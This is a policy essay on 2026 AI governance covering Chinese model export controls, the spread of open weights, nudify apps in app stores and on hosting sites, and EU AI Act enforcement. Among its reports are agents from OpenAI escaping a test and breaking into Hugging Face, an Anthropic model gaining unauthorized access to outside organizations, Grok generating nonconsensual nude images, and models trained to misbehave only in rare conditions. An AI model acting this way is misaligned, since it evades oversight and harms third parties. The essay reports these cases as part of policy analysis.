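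*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026) summarizes the annex that sets the thresholds for large models. The draft restricts a model if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights), or ranks among the ten most capable models in the world. It also restricts models of any size trained on what Chinese law calls "important data", and bans exports of models trained on the more sensitive "core data".

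Rong's examples show why size alone would be a poor test. Three Chinese models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0, have more than 2 trillion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but still ranks in the top ten. The draft would not restrict the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which its developer has already published in full, or the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Baidu could not use that exemption for ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. Only a handful of companies seem to hold models this large, so officials would have far fewer companies to monitor than gun or chip regulators do.

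The Ministry of Commerce told reporters that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Providing access through an API, app or website does not count as exporting the model, nor does putting a lightweight version on a customer's device. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad does count, but a developer that uses its own overseas cloud can get an automatic license.

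Future open releases would also get automatic licenses, approved almost as soon as the company files. The draft therefore has the same oddity as the American rule. A Chinese developer would face a real review before installing its best model in one foreign customer's data center, but almost none before releasing it to everyone. Unlike the American rule, the draft would give Beijing a record of the release and a licensing procedure it could use if it later wanted to refuse a release.

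| | US rule, January 2025 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | More than 10^26 training operations | 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking |
| Private transfer abroad | License, with an exception for allies | License, automatic in some cases |
| Weights already public | Exempt | Exempt |
| New open release | Exempt | Automatic license |
| Hosted access | No new limits | Outside the controls |
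| Status | Repealed, never enforced | Draft, with registration required meanwhile |

The ministry gave misuse as one reason for the controls. For example, it wants to ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code because terrorists or criminals might obtain it. Rong points to another motive, keeping valuable companies Chinese. Manus, a startup that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese officials prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Officials writing a rule with that case in mind would naturally worry more about a sale to one American company than about a free download.

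### What DeepSeek and MiniMax registered

Until the final list takes effect, Chinese companies must register before they export any of the 40 technologies. The requirement covers selling the technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreigner take control of the company that owns it. Companies must state on the registration form who will receive the technology, in which country and for what purpose. They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

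On October 22 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that DeepSeek and MiniMax had been the first to register and had gone ahead with open release and overseas licensing. The Chinese wording is closer to completing a formality than to receiving permission, and the ministry's notice describes a filing, although an English report, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), made it sound like permission. Neither company had replied to questions from Reuters.

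The registrations also changed little for users. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. A single post by a state-linked account suggests at most that Beijing wanted companies to know that registering would not stop them from publishing.

### From one holder to many

Before publication, the developer has the only copies of the weights, apart from any it has given to chosen partners. It can test the model, delay it, add safeguards or delete it. A government that wants any of these things needs to deal with only one company, so a licensing requirement at this stage could be inexpensive to administer and, barring theft, almost completely effective.

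Once the developer posts the file, people download it and share copies, and other websites host their own. People may also alter the model by training it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning, or by compressing it to run on cheaper machines. Özcan and colleagues note that fine-tuning can defeat the developer's safeguards. Someone searching for exact copies of the original will miss these altered versions, because each is a different file.

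A recall of published weights would have to reach every copy. If 100,000 people downloaded a model, about as many as downloaded the plans for the Liberator gun in two days, and 99% deleted it when asked, 1,000 copies would remain. Any one of those could be copied for another 100,000 people. A dangerous toy missed by a recall is still only one toy, but a recall that removed 99% of the copies of a model might leave the harm almost unchanged.

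Publication therefore sets a deadline for finding faults. As an invented example, suppose a developer finds 60% of a model's serious faults before release, and outside researchers find another 30% over the following year. If the developer hosts the model, it can correct all 90%. If it has published the weights, the researchers' findings may help people defend themselves, but the faulty copies will still work, so only the first 60% count as prevented.

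Waiting is also easier to reverse than publishing, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. This is a good argument for caution with a model that would be the first to give the public a dangerous ability. It is much weaker when people can already download an equally capable model, since withholding another would protect hardly anyone. The argument could also justify endless delay if officials never had to say what would satisfy them.

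Users also benefit when a model can't be recalled. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 lost access to it for 18 days in June because Commerce sent a letter to Anthropic. A customer with its own copy of an open model could have kept using it throughout.

### What governments can still control

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are things a downloaded file does not include, such as the computers to run it on.

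A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just loading the model takes 25 H100s. Few people own that many. Most users of the largest open models will rent chips or pay a company to host the model, and that company can act as a chaperone in Kraakman's sense. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls that do not achieve their aims, and argues that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act.

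Hosting rules have a gap for small models. A model with 7 billion parameters needs only about 7 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and can run on a good laptop. If small models acquire a dangerous ability, there may be no host to regulate. Websites that distribute model files can take them down, but that doesn't remove copies on people's own machines.

Computing power is a more direct target, and the November 2026 rule on rented chips covers it. But the rule limits remote access only when a data center supplies companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries with more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A 2-trillion-parameter model needs 25 of these chips, so 760 could hold 30 copies. The rule may slow the training of new models and make it harder to serve very many customers, but it will not stop a small team from using a model that someone else has published.

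### Refusing to buy Chinese models

Governments can also refuse to buy products that use particular models. The United States could, for example, bar Chinese models from federal contract work. Such a ban would be fairly easy to enforce because a contractor that lies about its software risks losing the contract, which gives it an incentive to check its suppliers. Opioid distributors and chip sellers often had no comparable incentive. But a contractor may not know which model is inside a tool it buys, and a supplier may have modified the model. The fingerprinting tests that caught resellers substituting models could help, although they probably make some mistakes.

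It is less clear what danger the ban would prevent. A company sends its data to a Chinese developer when it uses that developer's hosted service, but not when it downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers. The remaining worry is the model's answers, such as insecure code written by accident or because someone trained the model to write it. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) would address this with mandatory safety testing, as for any other model.

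Inspectors can download open weights and test them without asking the developer, just as the West Virginia engineers could get hold of a Volkswagen without asking the company. But Volkswagen's cars also passed every official test for years. If a developer had trained a model to misbehave only in rare circumstances, an inspector could easily miss it. That risk may justify a ban for a few military or power-grid systems, where one missed fault could be disastrous, but it would be a weak reason to stop a food-delivery company from using a cheap model for customer service.

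Another worry is that users will become dependent on China. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to the strategy of Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker: give away the weights, sell the products around them, and profit from customers who cannot easily leave. The comparison is reasonable for a government that also buys Chinese cloud services and support. It fits an American company with its own copy less well, because nobody in China can switch that copy off. The company would depend on China mainly for the next version, and could switch to another developer's model if one were good enough.

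### Arguments over wider limits

Restrictions could also go well beyond government purchasing. According to Tech Policy Press, some Trump administration officials suggested they would soon impose export controls and other limits on Chinese open models, in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones. An industry campaign responded by opposing bans on open models, foreign or domestic. The industry knows the technology well but is not neutral, since chip makers and cloud companies earn money when customers run open models.

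The essay in Tech Policy Press agrees with the campaign that a ban would be a terrible idea, because open models help smaller companies compete and adapt AI to specialized uses. But it objects to also exempting open models from safety duties. It argues that developers can foresee many of the risks of ordinary use whether or not they publish the weights, and should have to reduce those risks to an acceptable level. This seems right in principle, but the developer of an open model would have to do nearly all of that work before release, and an American regulator has little power over a developer in Hangzhou. The duty would therefore often fall on whoever hosts the model in the United States.

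Another objection is that if the United States restricted its own open models, customers elsewhere might turn to Chinese ones. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. The rapid growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter partly supports the objection, since it shows that customers are willing to use them. But that growth happened without an American ban, so it doesn't show how much a ban would add.

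The argument also depends on China continuing to publish model weights, and its draft would currently allow open releases. But the Ministry of Commerce says it wants to work with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it, and the draft uses the same 10^26 threshold as the old American rule. These would give the two governments a starting point for a joint limit on publishing the most dangerous models. Such a limit would not cover developers in other countries, though, and neither government has shown much interest in restricting publication.

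An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would destroy the open access that makes these models useful. It also argues that the controls would do little about domestic misuse. The first point is close to true by definition, because a file that only approved people can download is no longer an open release. Supporters of control would answer that they want exactly this for a few very dangerous models. They have no similar answer to the second point, since a license required only for exports doesn't stop criminals in the United States from getting a model and misusing it there.

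Opponents can also argue that restrictions would lead to more unmonitored use. If the government barred American cloud companies from hosting a Chinese model, some customers would download it and run it themselves, without the host's filters or records. Others might turn to hosts abroad. The evidence for this is indirect. When Anthropic blocked Chinese customers, many bought access from resellers, and Anthropic could no longer tell who they were. But those customers wanted a product they could not get lawfully, whereas an American company that lost one open model could switch to another legal one. The cost of 25 or more chips would discourage most small users from hosting the largest models themselves. The danger of unmonitored use is greatest with smaller models, and with people who have a particular reason to avoid supervision.

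Any American license for publishing weights would also end up in court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks the government should build free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Both sides have respectable arguments. Researchers publish weights to share their work, much as they publish code, and the Third Circuit accepted in the gun-file case that code can be protected. But nobody reads billions of numbers for what they express, and a government would say it was regulating what the file can do.

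American courts have experience with licenses to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor has to decide quickly, go to court itself to stop a film, and carry the burden of proof there. Similar rules for weights would require a published standard, a short deadline and a judge who could see the government's evidence. The deadline would matter because even a 30-day review would use up 8% of the life of a model that its developer replaces after a year.

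These protections would make mistaken refusals less likely but would weaken security somewhat. A judge who needs a week to understand the evidence can order a week's delay, but if the deadline passes and the developer publishes the weights, a later ruling for the government cannot undo the release. Film censors faced a similar problem with less at stake, since a film could not help anyone attack a power grid. Congress could reduce the risk by applying the license only to models that fail a defined test for a few severe dangers, so that officials and judges would have few enough cases to examine each one properly. Commerce's handling of Fable 5, with its confidential letter and 90 minutes to comply, would have fallen far short of the *Freedman* standard.

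## App stores and model-hosting sites: tools for making fake nude images

Apple and Google decide which apps most people can easily get on their phones, and a couple of dozen websites do much the same for downloadable AI models. They need no government license, and no judge reviews their choices. Both the stores and the websites have carried tools, often called nudify tools, that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. These tools harm the person in the photograph, who is neither the buyer nor the seller. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) cites a count of cases reported in the press since 2023, which involved more than 600 students at 90 schools.

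### How the stores admit and remove apps

To offer an iPhone app, a developer has to register with Apple and submit the app for review. Apple checks it against published rules before it goes on sale, and also reviews updates. Google runs a similar process for its Play Store. App review is therefore a private form of pre-market approval. If a store finds a problem later, it can take the app down or close the developer's account.

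Apple and Google both ban nudify apps. Google's rules specifically mention apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* notes that until October 2026 Apple relied on broader bans, including one on anything "just plain creepy". The project is a research group that campaigns to hold large technology companies to account.

App stores take up to 30% of what users pay inside an app, so, like the opioid distributors, they lose a little money whenever they refuse to supply a product.

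An app store's refusal to carry an app matters less when users can get the app or a similar service elsewhere. Android phones come with Google's store but also let people install apps from other stores or directly from a website. In most countries, iPhone owners can install apps only through Apple, although the EU has made Apple allow other stores since 2024. Neither company controls what people do in a web browser, and one study cited by Daffalla and colleagues examined 20 websites that offer to make fake nude images without an app.

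### Three counts in one year

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project typed words such as "nudify" and "undress" into both stores and tested dozens of the apps that came up, along with others from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. It used AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist, and only the apps' free features. It found 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress the woman in the picture or put her in a bikini or similar. Since 38 were in both stores, that makes 64 different apps. The group repeated the exercise twice, with different searches:

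| Date in 2026 | Search | Apps found | Downloads | Revenue | Removed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Top results for nudify terms, plus CNBC's list | 47 Apple, 55 Google | 705 million | $117 million | 28 Apple, 31 Google |
| April | Top 10 results for 7 terms | 18 Apple, 20 Google | 483 million | $122 million | 15 Apple, 7 Google |
| October | Top 15 results for 14 terms | 135 in total | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | Some |

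The download and revenue figures are lifetime totals for each app, estimated by the analytics company AppMagic. The number of apps Apple removed in January comes from Apple, while the Tech Transparency Project counted 27.

The October search included general terms such as "AI photo editor", which bring up popular apps that most people use for other things, so the jump doesn't mean that the problem grew thirtyfold in six months. The apps found in October earned about 71 cents per download, compared with 17 cents for those found in January, which also suggests that the two searches found different mixes of apps. None of the counts shows how many people used an app to make a fake nude image.

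These apps took in $3.9 billion, a sum that Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, mistakenly describes as what the two companies made. At a commission of 30%, the stores' share would be at most about $1.2 billion, much of it from ordinary photo editing. For the apps on the January list, it would be at most $35 million, which is trivial for companies of this size. The stores seem more likely to have neglected the problem than to have wanted the money.

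The stores also helped users find these apps. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that in April, about 40% of the top results for its search terms were apps that could digitally undress women. Both stores also ran advertisements for such apps among the results, and their autocomplete suggested searches that led to more of them. By October, both had blocked searches for the four most obvious words.

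The October report, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), used accounts registered to a 13-year-old boy. Each account could download dozens of the apps, whether or not the testers had switched on parental controls. The controls depend on age ratings, which the stores base on what developers say about their own apps, so checking a user's age does little if an app's rating is wrong.

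### Fast removal, after somebody else looks

App stores act quickly once outsiders give them a list of nudify apps. In January, Google first told CNBC that it had suspended several apps, and within hours it had removed 31. In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). The letters listed eight apps on Apple's store and five on Google's (TechSpot, 2026, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify apps*). Apple had removed several apps within two days (Pal, 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*), and Google had removed some by July 21 (Magalhães, 2026, *Apple e Google banem apps que usam IA para criar nudes falsos*).

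Apps stay up longer before anyone complains than after. One app in the January report had been on Apple's store for about eleven months, since February 2025. The stores almost certainly knew about the general problem, because 404 Media had reported in 2024 that Google was promoting such apps. 404 Media also covered the April findings in *App Stores Push Users Toward Nudify Apps, New Research Shows*.

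Two of the 28 apps that Apple removed in January later returned to its store, according to *Dozens of nudify apps found on Google and Apple’s app stores* (Bonifield, 2026). An app's return may be justified if its developer has fixed it. In April the Tech Transparency Project retested two apps from its first report and found that they no longer produced nudity, although both still put women in bikinis.

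Removing an app from a store also does little about copies already installed. In October, apps that the stores had removed still worked on the test phones. Google already disables malware on Android phones remotely, so the stores could probably do more to disable these apps. Developers have even more control, because many of these apps process images on the developer's servers, where the developer can shut that processing off.

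### Apps that look ordinary

The Tech Transparency Project mostly looked for apps that appear in searches for ways to undress people. Daffalla and colleagues studied face-swap apps, which people mostly use to joke with friends. They collected 420 apps and were able to test 155, using four pairs of AI-generated pictures that varied by sex and skin tone.

Of the 155 apps, 109 (70%) put a face on a nude body in all four tests. Another 16 refused some of the pictures, and half of those failed only when the person had dark skin. Only 30 refused every time. Popular apps were no safer than obscure ones, which suggests that the stores were not checking them more closely.

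None of the apps' store descriptions mentioned making nude images. A reviewer who checks only the descriptions and screenshots would therefore approve nearly all of the apps, many of which are otherwise acceptable. The only reliable way to find the unsafe ones is to try them. More than half of the unsafe apps charged for the nude-image feature, so the Tech Transparency Project's January count, which relied on free features, probably missed some.

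Testing the apps takes little money or time, though. Among the unsafe apps that charged for the feature, the average price was a little over $5. If each test took half an hour, one person could test all 155 apps in about two weeks.

Some developers hide the feature from reviewers. In 2026 AI Forensics, a research nonprofit, linked 444 app records to one network, though the apps were not all on sale at the same time. Yam News's *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能* (2026) reports that 27 were still on Google's store and 21 on Apple's on September 11. People who installed one of these apps from the store in the usual way saw a harmless tool, such as one for trying out hairstyles, while other users saw a tool for making sexual images.

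This is very close to what Volkswagen did, and more frequent reviews of the same sort would fail for the same reason. Apple told the magazine WIRED that the apps followed its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers changed the content afterwards. Apple removed 19 of them after WIRED gave it details of the network. Google had removed most of the apps before WIRED asked.

But a developer with a hidden feature has to tell customers about it. AI Forensics found more than 84,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms since January 2026 that matched the network's pattern. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and stopped 209 apps from advertising. App stores could learn a lot by reading these advertisements, because their inspectors would see what customers see.

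Apple tightened its guidelines on October 16, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it about the findings on teenagers. The guidelines now explicitly prohibit apps that generate intimate images without consent, and they are stricter about hidden features. The changes give Apple a clearer reason to remove such apps but don't help it find them.

### Grok and the stores

The January report came out during a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People on X, Musk's social network, were asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Daffalla and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok produced 6,700 such images an hour at its peak. Regulators in several places, including the European Commission, opened investigations.

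Three Democratic senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups called on Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores, but neither company did. X first limited the image feature to paying subscribers, then promised to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes.

Apple privately threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to a letter reported by NBC News and cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). By April, Grok's own app was refusing to undress women in the Tech Transparency Project's tests.

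Apple's private threat may have been the best outcome for users, since the product improved and nobody lost access to it. Regulators and senators were also applying pressure at the time, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement was due to Apple. Smaller developers had less chance to negotiate. Apple warned some of them in January, but it removed 28 apps. A store may also hesitate to remove an app that millions of its customers want.

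Fixing Grok's own app also did not fix every product that used the model. In April the Tech Transparency Project tested a different app that sent its users' requests to xAI, and the app produced a topless image. The developer tightened the settings and said he had not known Grok could do this. Since xAI hosts the model, it could have blocked these requests for all such apps at once, while an app store has to find each app separately.

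### Civitai and the payment companies

Someone with a suitable computer doesn't need an app, because they can download an image model. People also adapt these models to depict a particular person and share the adapted versions, called model variants.

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, identified almost 35,000 image-model variants for making deepfakes of real people. People had downloaded these variants nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Most were hosted on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. The researchers examined more than 2,000 variants in detail and found that 96% targeted women. Some targets were celebrities, but others were Instagram users with few followers. The files' descriptions and labels indicated that many were intended for sexual images. Hosting sites' terms of service supposedly banned this, but the researchers found loopholes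 and weak enforcement.

The harm is hard to estimate from the download count, because one person might make thousands of images with a variant while another never opens the file. But people who download a model of a particular private individual do so deliberately.

In May 2025 Civitai banned AI models of real people altogether. It cited new laws and pressure from payment companies, and it lost its card processor at about the same time. Its own terms had not kept these models off the site in its first two and a half years, but the threat to its income did.

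Payment companies meet Kraakman's conditions better than most gatekeepers do. A few card networks handle a large share of online payments, and they lose almost no money by refusing to serve a site like Civitai. Sherman recounts that in August 2025, 47 attorneys general of states and territories wrote to technology and financial companies, asking them to act against sexual images made without consent.

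Payment companies see a business but not the files it hosts, so they can't pick out the harmful models and instead push for a broad rule. Civitai's ban applied regardless of a model's purpose, so it must have removed some harmless ones. If a payment company loses nothing by refusing a business, it has no reason to decide carefully, and the business usually has nobody to appeal to. Someone who runs a lawful but embarrassing business could lose it in the same way.

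The ban also could not remove copies people already had, since nobody can recall published weights. In July 2025, 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models had reappeared on another large hosting site. That would be about a seventh of the 35,000, if the two counts cover the same kind of model. Others may be in private collections. Card companies have no influence over volunteers who give the files away, though they might have some over the site that stores them.

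### Two stores and two dozen hosts

Model-hosting sites far outnumber major app stores. In *AI Exchange Platforms*, Schneider and Abraham (2025) list 26 services that distribute AI models or applications built around them. They roughly estimate that the largest held 400,000 items and Civitai 230,000. Many of the others have nothing to do with images, but any of them could in principle host files that another site has banned.

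| | App stores | Model-hosting sites |
|---|---|---|
| Main gatekeepers | 2 | About two dozen, plus private archives |
| How to spot a harmful tool | Usually by testing it | Often from its name and labels |
| Speed of removal | Hours or days after a complaint | Civitai's general ban came after 2.5 years |
| Copies already obtained | May keep working | Keep working |
| Reappearance | 2 of Apple's 28 returned, and new apps kept arriving | More than 5,000 on another site within two months |

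Neither app stores nor model-hosting sites publish what it costs them to remove an item. The cost is probably lower for the hosting sites, because a model of a particular person is hard to find unless its name or label says who it depicts. A site could therefore search its own labels, much as the researchers did. App developers have learned to keep quiet about what their products can do, so a store has to pay someone to test them. But removal from a store is more effective, because the developer has fewer other places to distribute the app.

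### Laws and lawsuits

American federal law mainly covers the images rather than the tools used to make them. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, sites that host user content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law does not require app stores to remove the apps that made them. Daffalla and colleagues found that American law offers few ways to restrict the software, which leaves most of that task to Apple and Google.

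Some governments want to go further. In April 2026, Minnesota lawmakers were close to banning nudification apps outright, according to PetaPixel's *Apple and Google Direct Users to AI ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026). The British government announced in December 2025 that it would outlaw creating or supplying such tools.

In the United States, enforcement against the stores has so far consisted mostly of letters. A letter from San Francisco in July got results within days. In May, 55 civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026). Sherman, whose organization led that coalition, was still asking for legal action in December. The attorneys general have been more willing to sue the maker of a tool. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over sexualized images made with Grok.

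### Should the law make stores responsible?

The best argument for a duty on stores is that officials can reach them. Of the 70 Android apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested, only three came from developers in the United States, while 13 came from India and 10 from China. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that the network AI Forensics found also led back to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. An attorney general in Oregon has little hope of fining most of these developers, but Apple and Google are American companies that respond when officials contact them.

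Even a modest obstacle, such as removing an app from a store, could prevent a good deal of harm, because many of the people who make these images are not determined to do so. A 13-year-old who sees an advertisement for an app and tries it on a classmate's photograph might well not have looked for another way if the app had been unavailable. Nobody has measured how many such users give up when an app disappears, and a determined abuser can still use a website or download a model.

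Banning every app that can make a nude image would be a mistake, because the ban would cover many ordinary photo editors. Requiring a working safeguard would be better. When Daffalla and colleagues did their tests, Google already told developers of generative AI apps to block prohibited content, while Apple had no specific rule of this kind. The share of unsafe apps was 59% on Google's store and 80% on Apple's. Google's rule may have helped, though the stores differ in other ways, and a rule that 59% of apps fail to follow needs to be backed by testing.

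The main objection is that a legal duty would entrench Apple and Google. Apple has long defended its control over iPhone apps as a way to keep users safe, and a law that relied on that control would strengthen its case against allowing other stores. A small competitor might not be able to afford a team of testers or the risk of a large fine. Apple and Google also make their own AI image tools, so they would benefit from a broad power to reject other companies' tools as unsafe.

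This is a serious objection to making stores strictly liable for every bad app, which would also push them to reject anything doubtful, but it is much weaker against a narrower duty. A law could require any store above a certain size to stop advertising nudify apps, test apps in the obvious categories before and after approval, act on complaints by a deadline, and give developers reasons and an appeal. Two weeks of testing would not bankrupt a small store, and a very small one could be exempt until it grew. The law could also require stores to respond to test results from outside groups, which have found most of the apps so far.

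## Inspecting AI models after release

Anyone can inspect a released AI model by opening an account or downloading the weights, much as outside researchers inspected nudify apps. Getting the developer to fix a fault is harder. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied rules on general-purpose AI, models that can do many different tasks, in 20 jurisdictions with no leading developer of their own. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on what they found, and only the EU placed a binding evaluation duty on developers.

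The United States has a testing body, CAISI, which examined Fable 5's safeguards in June, but CAISI is not a regulator either.

### What the EU can ask for and order

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission three main powers over general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. Under *Article 91* of the Commission's current text, it can ask a developer for technical documents and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. The request must state its purpose and a deadline. The Commission can fine a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

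If the answers are not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. It may hire independent experts and request access through an API or by other means, including source code. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, cite research which found that a rigorous audit requires the model's weights, training data and evaluation logs as well as API access.

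The third power is correction. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a developer meet its basic duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these fines became available on August 2, 2026. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

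The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mostly to give companies more time. The main dates now come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent | December 2, 2026 |
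| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | December 2, 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products such as toys | August 2, 2028 |

### Requests, but no recall yet

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Agence Europe counted more than 30 recipients. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the questions covered how developers secure their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release.

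In September a Commission spokesman said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The following month, the rules faced what Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called their first test, which concerned AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says the AI Office judged the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent formal requests for more.

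The Commission's publicly reported enforcement has so far consisted only of requests for information. This is unsurprising after four months, since under Article 92 the AI Office is generally expected to request information before it tests a model. The office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), or about one for each company that received a request. The amended Act provides for "adequate resources" for the AI Office but does not specify an amount.

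Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission could order a recall over incidents like these. The Act is a product law, and many of its duties begin when a company places a product on the market. A model that escapes during testing may not be on the market yet. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties cover a model's whole life, from the start of its main training run, but Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, said there was no clear consensus.

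A recall might also fail to fix the cause. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can say it has shut down one model and is using another. If the fault lies in how the company runs its tests, the next model could escape in the same way. Pandit suggests that regulators consider conditions such as cutting off internet access until the company has solved the problem. This seems more useful here than withdrawing a model.

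### High-risk systems and incident reports

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if people use it for certain sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants. Article 72 requires the provider of such a system to draw up a monitoring plan and collect data on how the system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. The provider must normally report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, but within 10 days if somebody has died and within two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

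Reports usually go to a national authority. When one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the amended Act generally puts the AI Office in charge instead.

These duties mostly have no practical effect yet. The two articles formally apply already, but the rules that define a high-risk system do not start until December 2027 at the earliest, so providers have little to report. The Commission published draft guidance on incident reports in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress after the July amendments, the Commission had not finished the guidance and several countries had not yet appointed their authorities.

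Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives a company a reason to launch a hiring system in November 2027 and then leave it unchanged, even though an inspector would rather the company improve it.

The AI Office has stronger inspection powers over the systems it supervises than Articles 91 to 93 provide for models. Under the European Union's amendments, its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order a company to preserve data, and charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it disobeys certain orders. But they can enter only premises in the EU, and the American developers do much of their work outside it.

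These procedures can also be slow. If a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate a system, the office has up to four months just to say whether it will. By then, a provider that replaces its model every year could be a third of the way to its next release.

### The Grok inquiries

When Grok was undressing women and children in photographs in January 2026, European regulators relied on laws about online platforms and personal data:

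| Authority | Law | Opened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Online Safety Act | January |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | January |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Data protection law | February |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | General Data Protection Regulation | February |

The platform laws concern what X did to protect its users from illegal images, and the privacy laws whether the companies had a lawful basis for using people's photographs and other data. A regulator can therefore find that X broke the law without testing Grok. Using existing laws saved time, because the AI Act had no ban on such systems in January and the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

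The AI Act's new ban, which took effect on December 2, covers systems intended to make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. An inspector can check for the second kind by asking a system for these images, much as Daffalla and colleagues did with face-swap apps.

The AI Office now supervises AI built into very large platforms such as X. The amendments to the AI Act direct it to start with the risk assessments that platforms already prepare under the Digital Services Act. But officials can use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so the AI Office may have to ask X again for evidence that the Commission already holds.

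### What government testers have found

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests.

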